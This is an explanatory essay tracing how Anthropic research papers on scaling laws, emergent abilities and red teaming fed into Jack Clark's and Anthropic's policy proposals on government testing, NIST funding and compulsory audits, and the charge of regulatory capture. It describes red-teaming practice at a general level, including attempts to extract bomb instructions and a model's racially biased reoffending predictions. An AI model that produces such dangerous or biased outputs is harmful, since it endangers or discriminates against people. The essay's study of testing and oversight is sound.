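*Predictability and Surprise*, the paper that owes most to Clark, starts from a regularity that makes large language models attractive to investors. Loss, a model's average error in predicting text, falls by a predictable amount as developers add computing power, data and parameters in the right proportions. This relation is called a scaling law. If C is the computing power used in training, and the other ingredients keep pace, then

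`loss ∝ C^(−α)`

where α is a small constant that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. With α at 0.05, for example, ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. A company can therefore estimate in advance what a bigger model will cost and roughly how much better it will be, which, Ganguli and colleagues argue, takes much of the risk out of the investment.

Loss is an average over an enormous range of text, so a single skill barely affects it. A particular ability can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. The developer may not know about the ability until somebody happens to try it, and by then the model may be in public use. Because companies also have strong economic, scientific and prestige motives to build these models, the paper predicted that they would keep deploying systems whose harms they couldn't foresee.

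"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" took most of its evidence for sudden abilities from other companies' models. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version did so 8 per cent of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80 per cent. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar pattern on a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25 per cent. Every version under 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, and the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60 per cent.

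Ganguli also ran a new experiment on an ability that nobody had meant to build. He gave Anthropic's models short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend. He compared the results with those of COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that journalists had found to be racially biased. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent for COMPAS. When the description stated the defendant's race, the model's false-positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders it predicted would reoffend) was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The model wrongly flagged fewer people than COMPAS did in both groups.

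The researchers thought nobody should use a language model for this purpose, and chose the case because its problems were glaring. It illustrates a hidden ability well but is a poor example of a sudden jump, because the racial disparity grew smoothly once models passed about 12 billion parameters.

### How sudden are the jumps?

Some of the jumps may come from how researchers score answers, as Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). A sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a three-digit answer right with probability p³. Scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent then correspond to getting about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of the digits right, which is a much more gradual improvement.

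This matters for forecasting, because a finer measure might have given some warning, but it matters less for safety. Instructions for something dangerous may be useless until they are fully right, so the jump can be real for the user even if a finer measure doesn't show it. Ganguli and colleagues had said that it wasn't clear when or why jumps happen, and that in their experience only a minority of tasks showed them.

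### What the papers asked for

*Predictability and Surprise* ends with five proposals:

- give academics enough subsidised computing power to study large models, for example through national research clouds;
- improve red teaming, with developers publishing their methods and perhaps paying outsiders who find faults;
- try new governance structures, such as outside oversight bodies or company directors who represent civil society, and turn voluntary good practice into regulation;
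- build better evaluation tools, including some that search for unknown abilities;
- study abrupt jumps, to learn how common they are and whether anything predicts them.

The first proposal was cheap by the standards of big science. Training a frontier model then cost roughly $1 million to $10 million, while the Large Hadron Collider had cost $5 billion to build.

In its section on governance, the paper also recommends that governments measure and monitor what deployed AI systems can do, citing an earlier proposal of Clark's. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, published in August 2021, four months before Anthropic's first alignment paper, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that officials lacked timely information about AI. They wanted governments to build their own capacity to collect it, for example by testing products on sale for bias and keeping records of harm.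 They predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would probably pay for measurement schemes that served "narrow commercial interests". Under their proposal, governments would test only what was commercially available, with no more access to a company's information than an ordinary customer could expect.

In the red-teaming paper, Ganguli and colleagues made a more specific proposal, that researchers agree on how to red-team models (who should attack, with what protection, and what counts as success) and how to publish the results. Organisations that attack their own models have good reasons not to publish, because the results are offensive and may embarrass them. Ganguli and colleagues consulted academics and people from three other companies before releasing their own data, but they still made that decision "in a vacuum" and would have preferred to make it in a neutral forum.

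The researchers' list of arguments for releasing the dataset is unusually candid. The crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold, so few others could afford to collect such data. The arguments against release included bad press for Anthropic and the danger that somebody would train a harmful model on the data. An independent researcher had already done something similar in June 2022, training a model on posts from a notoriously racist message board and then deploying it. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* later reported hundreds of thousands of downloads for one of its red-teaming datasets, presumably this one.

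### Testing, from the Senate to the Security Council

Clark took several of these ideas to the US Senate's commerce committee on 29 September 2022. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2022), he asked for computing power for universities, places to test AI systems, and a larger role for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement. A footnote cites *Predictability and Surprise* to support the statement that users sometimes find abilities in a model that its developers did not anticipate.

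Clark's case for academic computing closely resembles the paper's, though he doesn't cite it. Both say that the computing power used in the largest experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold while academia's share of such work shrank, and Clark's testimony cites OpenAI for this. He backed a National AI Research Resource, which a government task force was already planning, as the paper had noted. The testimony differed from the paper mainly in emphasis, since Clark presented testing to the senators as a way for America to compete with China as well as a way to prevent harm. He had an Anthropic model write his conclusion and disclosed this in the last footnote.

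Anthropic set out a budget for the NIST proposal in *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (April 2023). The company asked Congress to give the agency $15 million and 22 posts more for AI work than it had that year, which would have doubled its AI staff. Those figures included $5 million and about 11 posts that NIST had already requested. The money could pay for a voluntary testbed where developers would look for risks before release.

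Of all the documents, this memo has the clearest links to the papers. It cites Whittlestone and Clark for the claim that the government's ability to assess AI had fallen behind, and *Predictability and Surprise* for the claim that harmful behaviour can emerge unpredictably and become apparent only after deployment. The accompanying post, Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), attributes the second point to "our research" and says that the proposal builds on the Senate testimony. In VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost*, Clark himself promoted the proposal as something that "doesn't require anything too wild".

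In his briefing to the United Nations Security Council on 18 July 2023, Clark named none of the papers, but his reasoning was similar to theirs. He told the council that developers do not fully understand their systems, and that users find new purposes for them after release, some harmful (Clark, 2023, *AI Safety and Corporate Power*). He said that governments could not leave AI to a few competing companies and should invest in ways to test it. In the introduction to the published text, he treats the concentration of power as being as important as safety, and argues that solving safety alone could still leave society unstable. This argument follows the same line of thought as the paper's section on companies' motives, though he does not cite it.

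### From shared norms to compulsory tests

The 2022 papers mostly proposed that researchers and companies cooperate voluntarily, but by June 2023 Anthropic wanted the law to compel them. Its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), submitted to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that advises on technology policy, called for compulsory red teaming by outsiders before the release of advanced models. It also proposed that companies disclose their evaluations and register large training runs confidentially with their government before starting them. It suggested a provisional threshold of 10^26 total computing operations used in training.

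The comment links to *Predictability and Surprise* where it says that large models differ in kind from small ones, and to the red-teaming paper where it describes the company's practice. It also links to the Constitutional AI paper, which is not one of Clark's, as an example of stating a model's values openly. It requests research on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which *Predictability and Surprise* had suggested as a way to understand abrupt jumps. The comment also proposes grants so that people outside the leading companies can do useful work on smaller models, which is in some tension with the earlier paper's warning that many of the most surprising abilities appear only in large ones.

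A summary on Anthropic's website, *Charting a path to AI accountability*, softened some of the wording. It changed "require pre-registration" to "establish pre-registration" and no longer called the long-term evaluation standards "top-down", but it kept the demand for compulsory red teaming.

The 2022 red-teaming study found that crowdworkers might be unable to judge whether a model's instructions for making a bomb would work, and suggested asking specialist organisations. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) referred to the crowdworker research and turned to threats to national security. In October 2023 Anthropic published *Challenges in evaluating AI systems*, which discusses crowdworkers' ratings and attacks by national-security experts as separate methods, describes the difficulties of each, and ends with policy recommendations.

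That same month, Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) cautioned in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* against expecting too much of red-teaming as a way to hold companies to account. Anthropic had already conceded part of this in June, writing that failing to extract dangerous information from a model doesn't show that the information isn't there.

The Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 has a weaker connection to the papers. It tied Anthropic's safety measures to what a model can do, using levels that resemble those for biological laboratories. *Predictability and Surprise* had expressed the hope that voluntary practices of this kind would develop into regulation. The policy uses the phrase "building the airplane while flying it", and the paper had said that developers were "building the plane as it is taking off", but the saying is too common to prove a link.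 When Anthropic announced the policy, it thanked ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR, for originating the framework that inspired its own.

### Which came first

Clark described the papers as material for lobbying. In his 2023 forum reply about the policy team, he wrote that he and Ganguli had more or less co-written *Predictability and Surprise* and were briefing policymakers on much of its narrative. He added that the team had spent a lot of time with NIST because it thought existing safety tests weren't very good. Together with the footnotes, his reply establishes that Anthropic used the research in its policy work, but not whether the research changed what the company asked for.

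Whittlestone and Clark asked governments to learn to measure AI before any of the experiments appeared, so the experiments were not the source of this central request. They used NIST's tests of face-recognition software as a model. The Senate testimony and then the NIST memo used the same example, and the memo proposed a similar testbed for language models. Policy aims also appear to have influenced the papers. *Predictability and Surprise* lists policymakers first among its intended readers, and Lovitt advised on how to frame it for them. Its abstract says that the two new experiments were included "to illustrate our point".

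Evidence can illustrate a policy argument without being distorted. The addition figures came from OpenAI, and the red-teaming paper reported that Anthropic's own 14-conversation prompt gave no clear protection, an inconvenient result for the company. The policy argument would also have stood without the reoffending experiment.

The best case for the papers' influence is a change in position on how much access testers need. In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark thought an ordinary customer's access was enough for government testers. In June 2023 Anthropic told the telecommunications agency that such access was "insufficient for highly capable models", because further training often lets a model perform new tasks, and auditors need to be able to do that training too. It wanted regulators to know about large training runs early because new abilities tend to emerge in larger models. Both reasons appear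 in *Predictability and Surprise*. Research by other groups and the arrival of ChatGPT could also explain the shift, and the comment is the company's, so it doesn't show that Clark changed his own mind. Expert red teaming is a second plausible case, since the 2022 team had experienced the limits of crowdworkers firsthand, though other researchers were raising the same security concerns.

### The charge of regulatory capture

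Clark warned at the United Nations that governments unable to test AI would be at risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Critics have since accused Anthropic of pursuing it. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, responded to an essay by Clark about the dangers of AI by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting startups. Dario Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California safety law the company had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

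Critics can find some support in the early documents. In its 2023 comment, Anthropic opposed making developers solely liable for harm, asked for narrow disclosure rules, and wanted guidance on how AI companies could cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. It also said that auditors still relied heavily on the companies' own staff, a situation close to the one Whittlestone and Clark had warned about, though Anthropic acknowledged the conflict of interest.

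Other parts of Anthropic's policy positions don't fit the charge of self-interest well. A better-funded NIST would have made officials less dependent on what companies told them, and the threshold for registering training runs would have exempted small developers. Clark had also called for government monitoring well before Anthropic had a product to protect. This doesn't establish anyone's motives, since a company can sincerely support a policy that also benefits it.

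Governments have only partly adopted the testing and audit proposals. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, the figure Anthropic had suggested, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In its 2023 comment, Anthropic had called such thresholds a stopgap until better capability tests existed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) provides for external review of the company's risk reports. *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, still urged governments to require developers to report their models' capabilities, and said that benchmarks often fail to capture the important ones.
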